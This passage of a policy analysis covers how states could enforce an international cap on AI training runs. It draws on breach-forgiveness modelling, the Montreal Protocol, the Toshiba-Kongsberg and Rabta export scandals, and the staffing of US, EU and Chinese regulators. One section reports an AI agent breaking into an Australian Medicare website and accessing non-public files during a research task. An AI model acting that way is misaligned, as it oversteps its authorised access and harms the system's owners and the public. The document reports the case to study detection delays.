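A state whose company caused the breach can also help to end the cycle of retaliation. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared a "generous" version of tit for tat, which sometimes leaves a defection unpunished, with a "contrite" version, which accepts retaliation for its own mistake without retaliating in turn. The generous version did very well against players who had not adapted to errors. When the other players had adapted, the contrite version restored cooperation even faster and without the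 risk of exploitation. In an AI agreement, this would mean setting the penalty for an accidental breach beforehand and having the responsible state accept it without retaliating.

### How much longer a forgiving agreement lasts

Suppose two states sign an agreement, and each has a 5% chance every year of a private breach that comes to light. If the breaches are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95², or 9.75%. If any breach ends the agreement, it lasts on average

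1 / 0.0975 ≈ 10 years.

Now suppose that a breach ends the agreement only if it is still uncorrected after 90 days, and that governments correct 80% of breaches in time. Each state's annual chance of committing a breach that ends the agreement falls to 1%, the chance that at least one of the two states does so falls to 1.99%, and the agreement lasts about 50 years on average.

| Annual chance of a breach in each state | Share corrected within 90 days | Average life of the agreement | Chance that it lasts 20 years |
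|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 10 years | 13% |
| 5% | 50% | 20 years | 36% |
| 5% | 80% | 50 years | 67% |
| 30% | None | 2 years | Almost zero |
| 30% | 80% | 9 years | 8% |

The last row uses the earlier figure for an honest government with weak enforcement. An agreement between two such governments can end sooner than one between two strong enforcers that forgive no breaches, even if the weak enforcers correct four breaches in five. Agreements with more members also end sooner. With ten states at 5% each, an agreement would last about two and a half years under the strict rule and about ten years under the 90-day rule.

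### How a cheating government could use the 90 days

About 32,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. If the company is allowed to keep training while its government investigates, a cheating government can let it finish, fine it on day 89, keep the model, and do the same the next year.

The government should therefore have the 90 days to investigate and repair the breach, but only a few days to stop the chips. It should also have to seal the weights and stop anyone from using them, which matters most when the breach is discovered after the run has ended, as in the invented case. A government can secretly keep a copy of a sealed model, but using it widely would require many chips and risk exposure.

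Counting breaches also helps tell cheating states from honest ones. Suppose a state loses the benefit of the 90-day rule if it has visible breaches in at least two years out of any five. Over one five-year period, an honest state with strong enforcement has a 2% chance of losing the benefit. A state that cheats every year, with the 60% annual chance of exposure assumed earlier, has a 91% chance. The rule would be hard on honest states with weak enforcement, which have a 47% chance.

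Those states need help with enforcement, but it would be better to offer it when they join than after a violation, and to make it depend on their hiring the inspectors. Downs warns that if members respond to violations by sending money, other states may conclude that compliance is less urgent than they had thought. He also notes that a government's capacity to enforce an agreement is partly its own choice.

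None of these responses would deter a government that wants only one forbidden model and is willing to leave the agreement after getting it. The parties have to rely on catching the training run early to stop such a government.

### The Montreal Protocol's procedure

In 1992, members of the 1987 Montreal Protocol adopted the full version of its procedure for states that fail to comply, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/5*. Under the revised text in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex II* (1998), any member can write to the treaty's secretariat with concerns about another, along with corroborating information. The secretariat has two weeks to send the complaint to the accused state, which normally has three months to reply. The secretariat can also raise a case itself, and a state can report itself if it cannot comply despite its best efforts.

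A ten-member committee then looks for a friendly solution. It can gather information in the accused state only if that state invites it, and no state involved in a case may help write the recommendations on it. The annual meeting of all treaty members decides what to do. The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Annex V* lists three kinds of measure: help, including money and training; cautions; and suspension of specific treaty rights, such as those on trade, production or funding.

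Russia was the hardest early case. In 1995 it told the other members that it could not stop making the main banned chemicals by the 1996 deadline. The committee treated this as a self-report. Over Russia's objections, the members restricted its exports of the chemicals and made financial help depend on better reporting. Foreign donors later helped pay to close the factories, and Russia, still a member of the treaty, ended production in December 2000, about five years late.

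The procedure had been running for only six years when Victor assessed it in 1996. At its seventy-fifth meeting, in 2025, the committee told Armenia that it had not provided enough information to justify revising its baseline figures, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *List of Implementation Committee recommendations*. Most of the committee's work concerns matters this small, and regular contact over them probably makes it easier to raise a large one without seeming to accuse anybody of cheating.

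Friendly handling also worked partly because tougher measures were available. The treaty restricts trade in the chemicals with countries outside it, so leaving would have been costly. Downs and his colleagues examined 50 environmental agreements and found that 35 had either no enforcement provisions or only non-binding arbitration. But the agreements that had changed behaviour most also tended to have the strongest enforcement, with a correlation of 0.74. Downs calls the measure of change crude, and the correlation doesn't prove that enforcement caused the change. Still, the finding is a reason not to copy the Montreal committee without the trade measures that supported it.

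The timetable would also need to be shorter. The ozone layer could recover from a five-year delay in Russia, but a company can finish a forbidden training run before the three months allowed for a reply are over.

### From notification to suspension

The table adapts the Montreal procedure to a training cap. The deadlines are illustrative and run from the day the home government learns of the breach, whether from its own inspectors or a rival's complaint.

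| Deadline | What the government must do | What happens if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Notify the other parties, halt the run, and preserve the logs and weights | Members stop selling it advanced chips |
| 14 days | Give the other side's inspectors access to the site, job logs and payment records | The parties stop presuming that the breach was accidental |
| 90 days | Report its findings, and either bring charges or explain why not | It may not license any new large training runs |
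| 1 year | Make up for the computing used above the cap | The other parties may suspend their own duties |

If the chips are in another country, as in the invented case, the host state needs the same three-day duty to halt them. Otherwise the home government could miss its deadline because it has no authority over the building.

The 90-day deadline requires only a decision on charges, because a fair trial can take years. The other side should be able to read the evidence and attend the trial. A light sentence does not prove bad faith, since courts in many countries are independent of the government. But a government that never brings charges after serious breaches should have to explain why.

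Negotiators could make up for the breach by letting the rival state train one model of the same size. This restores the balance and may be the easiest remedy for an angry parliament to accept. It also doubles the number of forbidden models, which makes no sense if the models are dangerous no matter who has them. Downs points out that a punishment does not have to copy the offence, as long as it is severe enough. The offending state could instead give up some of its own computing. The company in the invented case used about 10^26 operations more than the cap allowed, so its government might have to keep 29,000 H100s idle for 100 days, or three times as many if it reported late. Inspectors can check that chips are switched off more easily than they can check what running chips are doing.

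Suspension should come in stages and be easy to reverse, so that a government that has missed one deadline still has a reason to meet the next. Someone must also have the power to impose it. If both the United States and China must agree before a penalty takes effect, each can block penalties against itself. World trade law had this problem before 1995, because the losing country could block a ruling. Under the new rules Downs describes, rulings took effect unless every member, including the winner, voted to reject them. An AI agreement could likewise make penalties automatic unless both sides agreed to waive them. Even so, a losing country can now stall a trade ruling by appealing, because the United States blocked new appointments to the appeals body, which has had too few judges to hear cases since December 2019. An AI agreement would have to keep working even if one side refused to appoint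 anyone.

Governments may also set the penalties too low on purpose. Downs suggests that they accepted weak penalties in the older trade agreement because each expected that it would sometimes want to break the rules, for instance in a severe recession. If leaders think the same way about an AI cap, they will set a penalty low enough that a rich state can accept it and build a model that exceeds the cap.

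### When the breach is a leak

A government can't halt a leak of model weights or return the copies. If every leak counted as an uncorrected breach, a single theft could end the agreement. Both sides would then be free to train something stronger, and anyone who had the leaked model would still have it.

The agreement should therefore define correcting a leak as the steps a government takes to limit the harm. The government would have to warn its partners within three days and tell them what the model can do, including which kinds of software it can attack. By day 90 it should have helped the owners of vulnerable systems repair them, secured the developer's remaining models, and had outside experts try to steal those models. The developer should not receive a licence for another large run until it passes that test. If the leak came from carelessness, the developer should also pay for the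 repairs.

A matching allowance would serve no purpose if anyone can download the weights. If only one government has obtained them, the other could receive supervised access to test the model and prepare its defences. The testing should happen at the original developer's site, because giving the weights to another holder would create another chance of a leak.

If a company publishes forbidden weights deliberately, its government should still get credit for warning others and repairing the damage, but it should also prosecute the executives and bar the company from further large training runs. Otherwise another company could publish a model, apologise and keep the customers it had gained.

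### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In the 1980s, the United States and its allies faced an irreversible breach by private parties. They belonged to CoCom, an informal committee that agreed on a list of technologies its members would not sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom had no treaty and no power to punish anyone, so each government enforced the list at home.

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker half owned by the electronics company Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four large milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could cut along nine axes at once and shape propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter and harder to find. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, an arms company owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computers that controlled them. CoCom's rules forbade the sale. Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry, MITI, that the machines were a simpler two-axis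 model, and Kongsberg misled Norwegian officials in a similar way. The machines reached a Leningrad shipyard in 1982 and 1983, and Toshiba Machine sold four smaller ones in 1984.

In December 1985 Kazuo Kumagai, who had worked in Moscow for a Japanese trading company involved in the deal, reported it in a letter to CoCom. MITI questioned Toshiba Machine and accepted its denial. American officials kept pressing, and Norwegian investigators found evidence at Kongsberg. Japanese police did not raid Toshiba Machine until the spring of 1987, about 16 months after Kumagai's letter and more than four years after the first delivery.

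#### Penalties for the companies

MITI banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to the Soviet bloc for a year. The chairman and the president of its parent company, Toshiba, resigned. In March 1988 a Tokyo court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, about $16,000, and gave two of its managers suspended prison sentences. The time limit for prosecuting the main sale had expired, so the case covered only later deliveries of parts and software. Norway closed Kongsberg's trading subsidiary.

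Many Americans thought this was far too little. Members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio with sledgehammers outside the Capitol, and in June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to ban all Toshiba and Kongsberg products for at least two years. The Reagan administration and American companies that relied on Toshiba parts opposed such a broad ban. Congress passed a narrower law in August 1988. It banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years and barred the US government from buying from them or their parent companies for the same period, with exceptions.

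#### Changes in Japan and Norway

The pressure had already changed enforcement in Japan and Norway. In September 1987 Japan raised the maximum prison sentence for the most serious export offences from three years to five, and the maximum ban on a company's exports from one year to three. MITI increased its export control staff from about 40 to about 80. Norway passed a new export control law in December 1987, with prison sentences of up to five years.

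The United States mainly penalised the companies and used the threat of wider sanctions to make their governments enforce the rules. CoCom survived until 1994, when its members dissolved it after the Cold War. The American response is probably the best precedent for dealing with a private breach without ending an agreement. MITI could have hired 40 more inspectors at any time but did so only after the scandal, so the technical help favoured by Chayes and Chayes might not have had the same effect as American pressure.

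Under the 90-day rule, counted from Kumagai's letter, Japan's MITI would have been in default by the spring of 1986, when it had done little more than ask the company whether it was guilty. A limited penalty then might have prompted a proper investigation a year sooner.

The precedent is weaker for the United States and China. Japan and Norway were allies that depended on American military protection, and neither wanted the Soviet Union to have quieter submarines. A Chinese or American company that broke an AI cap might produce a model its own government would like to keep. The harm was also hard to estimate. Figures cited in Congress for restoring the American lead ran as high as $30 billion, although Soviet submarines had started to become quieter before the machines arrived. Requiring full compensation for an AI breach would lead to the same dispute over how much harm the breach caused,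 which is another reason to prefer a fixed penalty in idle chips.

### How late a government may learn of a private failure

Deadlines that start when a government learns of a breach are of little use if it learns very late. A 2026 case in Australia shows that a government can take a long time to find out, even when the company eventually reports itself.

On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of public models. Coker (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that it accessed both public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages released to parliament to reconstruct what followed.

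OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff saw the email about 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox, and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach, according to Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*.

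92 days passed between the breach and the day the prime minister's office heard of it. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the breach and another 29 to report it, and the Australian government took the last nine to pass the news upwards. If a company had started a 100-day training run on 19 June, the run would have been almost finished by the time the office heard.

The comparison is imperfect because the agent broke into a computer system and did not violate an international AI limit. Australia was also the victim, whereas under an AI limit the developer's own government most needs to know about a breach. But a company hiding a forbidden run would have much less reason to report itself than OpenAI did. An agreement therefore needs a separate deadline for companies to tell their government, perhaps 24 hours after any employee responsible for compliance learns of a breach. It also needs to require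 companies to check for breaches continuously, because OpenAI took longer to find the break-in than to report it.

### The US-China incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other. Stan (2026) notes in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House did not define an incident, although in earlier talks the Americans had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security.

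The details were still undecided after the summit. *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) reported on 3 October that Washington was preparing a proposal. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026). Staffing matters because even an honest warning can sit unread for a day and a half, as the Medicare email shows.

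Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a fuller arrangement in which the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange information routinely, set procedures for notifying each other, and review incidents together. Their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea. That forum has lasted, but China suspended its meetings in August 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they resumed only in 2024. An AI channel should therefore have rules that keep it open during unrelated disputes, though either government could ignore them.

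The channel would probably work better for accidents than for breaches. Downs gives notification of nuclear accidents as an example of an arrangement that needs no enforcement, because neither side gains by breaking it. A government whose company has lost control of a dangerous model is in a similar position, since it may need the other side's help. A government that discovers an illegal training run at home has less reason to report it, because reporting means admitting a breach, and staying silent might let it keep the model. To make the channel work for breaches of an AI limit, negotiators would have to penalize late reporting much more heavily than prompt reporting. They could reduce the idle-chip penalty for a government that reports within three days and triple it for one that waits for its rival to find out.

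## The enforcement capacity an agreement would require

A government can report a breach only if someone finds it. Before relying on a state's promise, its rivals should therefore look at its laws, inspectors and budgets, which are easier to examine than its intentions.

| What the state needs | Minimum content | How a rival could check it |
|---|---|---|
| A law that binds private developers | An offence that covers companies, their directors and the foreign companies they control | Read the law, then look for a case in which a court upheld a penalty |
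| An agency with technical staff | Engineers who can audit a training log | Count people in post, and have both sides' inspectors audit the same sample log |
| A register of chips and large data centres | Owner, operator, location and number of chips | Compare it with chipmakers' sales, electricity use and satellite images |
| Powers of entry and seizure | Entry within a day, and authority to stop a run before any trial | Join an unannounced inspection and time it |
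| Penalties that deter | Fines larger than the expected gain, and prison for people who lie | Compare the fines collected with the companies' revenue |
| Protection for whistleblowers | A secure channel and a ban on retaliation | Ask how many tips led to inspections, and interview former employees |
| Partners in host states | Officers abroad and agreements to share records | Ask the host states how quickly they get answers |

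Almost any government can pass a law and open an office, so most of these checks are for signs that officials use their powers. The most convincing check is to attempt a breach. In 2007 undercover investigators from the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, applied for a licence to buy radioactive material in the name of a fake company. The nuclear regulator granted the licence within 28 days, and the investigators altered copies of it so that they could order far more material than it allowed.

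The parties to an AI agreement could permit a few tests of each other's enforcement every year. For example, a rival's agent might try to rent 3,000 H100s through a shell company to see whether the provider's report reaches the regulator. Both governments would have to agree beforehand not to treat the testers as spies.

### The US export-control bureau

The Bureau of Industry and Security is the closest thing the United States has to an enforcer of AI limits, because it already polices exports of AI chips. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026), the bureau's head, told Congress in July that its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions, with 25 officials stationed overseas. He asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials overseas. According to a bill described in Export Compliance Daily's *House Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025), one overseas officer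 often covered several countries, and dozens of countries had none.

These officials enforce controls on AI chips and many other products, from machine tools to software. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), each agent handled an average of 26 cases and 19 leads. An agent who works 220 days a year can spend about five days on each case or lead.

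Congress seems willing to spend more. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would give the whole bureau $450 million, nearly double its 2026 budget. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give it $414.2 million. A rival should still wait to see how many people the bureau hires, since a funded position may stay empty for years.

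The bureau has become much tougher on the companies it catches. Its penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, Kessler reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Mollenkamp, of the news service CQ-Roll Call. Fine revenue is a poor measure of an agency enforcing a training cap, because an agency that deterred all ten or so companies able to break the cap would collect nothing. The number and speed of its inspections would be a better measure.

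### The EU AI Office

The European Union has broader powers over AI developers but fewer people to use them. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against companies that provide general-purpose models. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the powers of the Commission's AI Office. The office can demand documents (Article 91), evaluate a model and ask for its source code (Article 92), and order a company to reduce a risk or take a model off the market (Article 93). Article 101 provides for fines.

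A company must tell the European Commission when it realises it is building a model in the most advanced class, according to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. That gives the EU the beginnings of a register of training runs. But the AI Act does not cap training, and the AI Office's strongest measures concern the sale of a model. To enforce a cap, the Office would need clear authority to enter a data centre and stop a run.

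*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Office had 145 staff in July, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff. Christoph cites a recommendation by the policy group Pour Demain that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The AI Office started quickly, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The Office still depends heavily on what companies choose to tell it. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter which complains that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations,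 and which asks the EU to build the capacity to verify how much computing companies use.

National governments have been slower. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that by March 2026, about seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be its contact for enforcing the Act. A rival could check that kind of failure without inspections.

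### Three American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, and the law protects employees who warn about catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report an incident within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' November 2026 article *New York RAISE Act*. Illinois's SB 315 will be the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

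None of these laws limits the size of the models a company may train. A national agency could still draw on the incident reports, the protected whistleblowers and, in Illinois, the auditors. California's threshold, like the invented cap, is probably too high, because a new company could train models as large as most of Anthropic's 2026 releases without coming under SB 53.

### Penalties beside revenue

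The table compares maximum fines with the revenue of a company that takes in $500 million a year and of Google's parent Alphabet, which took in about $403 billion in 2025. The American export rule does not cover training runs, so its row shows what a similar penalty would be for a run of 10^26 operations, based on the $140 million it would cost to rent the computing.

| Rule | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million | Share of Alphabet's revenue |
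|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 0.2%, then 0.6% | 0.0002%, then 0.0007% |
| US export rule, applied to the $140 million rent | Twice the transaction, or $280 million | 56% | 0.07% |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | A little over 3% | 3%, or about $12 billion |

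Alphabet takes in $1 million in revenue about every 80 seconds, so the state fines could hardly deter it. Those fines were meant to make companies publish documents and report incidents, and enforcing a training cap would require much larger ones. The company in the earlier example expected to gain $2 billion and had a one in four chance of getting caught, so deterring it would take a fine above $8 billion. A fine of 3% of revenue would exceed that only for a company with revenue above $267 billion. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would risk $300 million at most.

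The American export rule has a different weakness. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, the bureau's enforcement chief, Peters (2026), told Congress that its financial penalties were too low to deter bad actors. The chip-equipment maker Applied Materials had just agreed to pay $252 million for illegal exports, the legal maximum but less than 1% of its annual revenue. *Congressman Keith Self Introduces Bill to Strengthen Enforcement* (Office of Congressman Keith Self, 2025) describes a proposal to raise the limit to four times the value of the transaction. For the invented run, that would be $560 million, far less than $8 billion.

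Fines alone will therefore not deter a young company with a very valuable model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Penalties* lists two stronger sanctions: prison terms of up to 20 years and a ban on taking part in exports. An AI law could pair prison for executives with a ban on buying advanced chips. The ban might be worse than a fine for a developer that needs new chips every year.

### China's regulators and local officials

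China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, has considerable power over companies. In 2022, it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) for breaking data laws. It reviews most chatbots before companies offer them to the public. By the end of 2024, it had registered 302 generative AI services, and in a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, it acted against more than 3,500 apps, bots and other AI products.

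That record shows the regulator can punish a large company, but it is little evidence that its staff could audit a training run. Most of its AI work concerns content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China, so the rules would not cover a secret run. China also does not publish staffing figures for AI enforcement comparable to Kessler's. A rival government would have to request those figures and meet the inspectors to judge their capacity.

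The other difficulty is that provinces and cities do much of the everyday enforcement in China, and their leaders are promoted partly for bringing in investment and growth. A city that owns shares in a developer, as Hangzhou's funds do in Z.ai, has a reason to warn that developer before an inspection.

China's central government faced local evasion of its air pollution rules. In 2016 investigators caught environmental officials in Xi'an blocking air monitors with cotton gauze to improve the readings. Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond reported in 2018 that coal plants in the most strictly regulated regions had recorded large falls in sulphur dioxide that satellite data did not confirm. Beijing responded by sending its own inspection teams into every province. The first round, which ended in 2017, led to disciplinary action against about 18,000 officials.

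China's central government can evidently overcome local resistance when it cares enough, though in this case it took years. For an AI limit, it should employ the inspectors itself and move them between provinces. A rival could ask who pays the inspectors and whether city officials learn of visits in advance. China would also have a legal reason to want reliable inspectors, because if city officials helped a company hide a training run, that would count as China's own act.

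### Legal and political limits in the United States

An American president's signature alone can't make a treaty enforceable against companies. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that some treaties bind the country internationally but have no force in American courts until Congress passes a law. Congress would also need to write that law precisely. In *Bond v. United States* (2014), the Court refused to apply the statute implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention to a woman who spread chemicals on her rival's door and mailbox, because Congress had not clearly indicated that the statute covered local crimes.

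Companies could also contest the penalties. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose fines for fraud through its own judges, because defendants had a right to a jury. An AI agency should therefore expect to prove its largest cases in an ordinary court. Companies could also resist demands for data. Bernabei and colleagues cite Apple's 2016 fight with the FBI over access to a suspect's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, so the courts never settled whether the government could force a company to help unlock a device.

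Political limits may matter more, because they can weaken an agency without any change in the law. In March 2025 the White House withheld $20 million that Congress had approved for the export-control bureau, about 10.5% of its budget, according to Washington Trade & Tariff Letter's *BIS Budget Cuts Draw Further Fire*. Early that year, licensing officers were also told to stop processing licences, and the pause lasted months, according to Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. A later government shutdown lasted 43 days. If AI inspectors were off work for that long, a company with 68,000 H100s could complete a run of 10^26 operations in their absence.

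Congress could protect inspectors from government shutdowns by funding them through fees on developers, much as banks pay for the office that supervises national banks. Protecting them from a president who doesn't want them to act would be harder. State AI laws are a weak substitute, since Congress can override them. In December 2025, Trump also ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them.

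American politics also affects enforcement in other countries. After the EU announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for large platforms, Trump said the bloc would pay "a very big price", Soares reports. European regulators might hesitate to punish an American developer if they expect tariffs in return.

### West Germany after Rabta

Japan doubled its export-control staff after the Toshiba scandal. West Germany made larger changes a few years later, after a private company helped Libya build a chemical weapons plant.

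In the 1980s Imhausen-Chemie, a family-run company in the Black Forest, organised the supply of a plant at Rabta, south of Tripoli, that Libya described as a pharmaceutical factory. The company's paperwork gave the destination as Hong Kong. A subsidiary of Salzgitter, an industrial group owned by the West German state, drew up some of the plans.

The West German government had early warnings. Its embassy in Moscow passed on a tip about Imhausen in July 1985, according to the government's February 1989 report to parliament. American officials presented their evidence to Chancellor Helmut Kohl in November 1988, but his government said it had no proof. The *New York Times* published the American allegations on 1 January 1989. Prosecutors opened a criminal investigation that month, about three and a half years after the tip. In June 1990 a court sentenced the company's head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen,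 to five years in prison. When Libya gave up its chemical weapons in 2004, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas, which it had made at Rabta.

In response to the scandal, the German parliament raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to 15 in the most serious cases, and made it a crime for Germans to help build weapons of mass destruction anywhere in the world. Exporters of sensitive goods had to name a board member personally responsible for compliance. Fewer than a hundred officials had handled export licences in the late 1980s, but the separate Federal Export Office that opened in April 1992 had several hundred. The discovery that German companies had also supplied Iraq's weapons programmes added to the pressure for these changes.

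German customs investigators also gained the power to tap phones and open mail before anyone had committed an export offence. The Constitutional Court struck down that power in 2004 because the law granting it did not protect privacy well enough. An AI agreement should therefore avoid relying on a surveillance power that a court may later remove.

In 1988 West Germany was rich and well governed, but its export controls were weaker than a rival would have guessed from its general competence alone. Reforming them took more than three years, long enough for about ten consecutive 100-day training runs. A state joining an AI agreement would therefore need most of its inspectors in place before the cap took effect.

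### Letting outsiders grade a state

A country that examines a rival's enforcement will tend to find what it expects. An agreement could instead have an international body examine enforcement, and there are three useful models for such a body.

#### Counting nuclear material

The International Atomic Energy Agency requires each state under its standard inspection agreement to keep a national system of accounts for nuclear material. Operators measure what they hold, the state reports the totals, and inspectors check them independently. At the end of each period, the agency calculates the material unaccounted for:

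opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock.

The same calculation works for chips. If a country starts the year with 500,000 H100s, buys 100,000, scraps or exports 20,000, and counts 577,000 at the end, then 3,000 are missing. The missing chips could perform about 10^25 operations in 100 days, a tenth of the hypothetical cap.

This method produces a number that both sides can check. But it measures the stock of chips and reveals little about whether officials would prosecute a well-connected company. It also works only if the records are honest, which South Korea's were not in 1982.

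#### Grading the fight against money laundering

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, grades national authorities. Experts from other countries compare a country's laws with FATF's 40 recommendations, then visit and judge how well its system achieves 11 outcomes in practice, such as convicting money launderers and confiscating their profits. FATF's members discuss the experts' draft report and jointly adopt the final grades. FATF may put countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" until they fix them.

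Banks and investors react to the Financial Action Task Force's grey list, so it works as a penalty even though it imposes no sanctions. In a 2021 paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of its economic output.

The FATF's separate grade for results is the part of its system most worth copying. In 2022 the FATF reported that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws and rules, up from 36% in 2012, but that many countries still struggled to take effective action. Its current round of evaluations runs on a six-year cycle, which would be too slow for AI. An AI agreement would need a short review every year.

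#### Certifying jurisdictions

*International Governance of Civilian AI*, a 2023 proposal by Robert Trager, Ben Harack, Anka Reuel and colleagues, would have an international organisation set minimum standards for regulating AI and certify countries whose regulators met them. It would not certify individual companies. Members would refuse to import goods that relied on AI from uncertified countries and would stop selling those countries chips and other inputs.

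Each state would then inspect its own companies, so foreigners would see fewer commercial secrets, and the international body could stay small. Every company in a country would also have an interest in good enforcement, because they could all lose their export markets if their regulator were careless.

Aviation already has a system of this kind. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) rates other countries' aviation authorities, and airlines from a country with a failing rating can't add new flights to the United States. The FAA downgraded India in January 2014. India's cabinet approved 75 more full-time inspectors that month, and India regained its rating in April 2015.

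The proposal is less convincing for the largest AI powers. Few countries could stop importing everything that relied on American or Chinese AI, so decertifying either country would be a weak threat. The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which leaves out a training run in an army laboratory. Certification would probably help most in host states such as Malaysia, which need access to foreign chips and can gain it by hiring inspectors.

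#### Politics, cost and paper compliance

Members of a grading body can use it against their enemies. In 2021 India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, said his government's efforts had helped keep Pakistan on the FATF's grey list. A grading body may also treat powerful countries leniently. The FATF rated the United States non-compliant in 2016 on identifying the real owners of companies but never put it on the list. An AI body could reduce this bias by using measurable tests, such as how many missing chips inspectors found or how many days they took to enter a site, and publishing the results. This would make the facts harder to dispute, though members would still argue about the consequences.

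Small states with no large data centres would object to the expense of preparing for an evaluation. The International Atomic Energy Agency offers simpler reporting to countries with very little nuclear material. An AI agreement could likewise accept a short annual declaration from a country with no large cluster, backed by chipmakers' sales records and an occasional visit. A country that wanted to attract large data centres would have to build an inspectorate first, and could charge the operators for it.

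States can also learn to pass the examination without enforcing the rule. They may train inspectors to give good presentations, or prosecute a few small companies just before a visit. Undercover rentals and surprise inspections are the best safeguard, because officials can't prepare for them. No grading system will reliably catch a government that enforces the rule well against everyone except one favoured company, so a good grade should never exempt a state from investigation after a breach.

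### Staff for ten developers and fifty data centres

The table describes a hypothetical country with ten frontier developers and fifty large data centres that wants to enforce a training cap. It assumes that each employee works 200 days a year. The workloads are guesses that readers can replace with their own.

| Task | Assumption | Staff |
|---|---|---|
| Teams based at developers | Five people at each of the ten | 50 |
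| Data centre inspections | Four unannounced visits a year to each site, at 40 working days per visit | 40 |
| Register and customer reports | A fixed team that compares chip sales, rentals and electricity use | 20 |
| Licences for large runs | 60 applications a year, at 50 working days each | 15 |
| Attempts to steal weights | One test of each developer a year, at 300 working days each | 15 |
| Investigations | 100 cases and leads at a time, five per investigator | 20 |
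| Emergency desk | Two posts staffed day and night, at five people per post | 10 |
| Officers in host states | One in each of ten countries | 10 |
| Whistleblower office | A fixed team | 5 |
| Lawyers | A fixed team | 15 |
| Management, training and support | A quarter of the 200 people above | 50 |
| Total | | 250 |

Each investigator would have about a ninth of the caseload of an American export agent, because a breach may be over in 100 days. The developers need permanent teams to monitor them, because a company with a very large site can hide a forbidden run among its lawful work.

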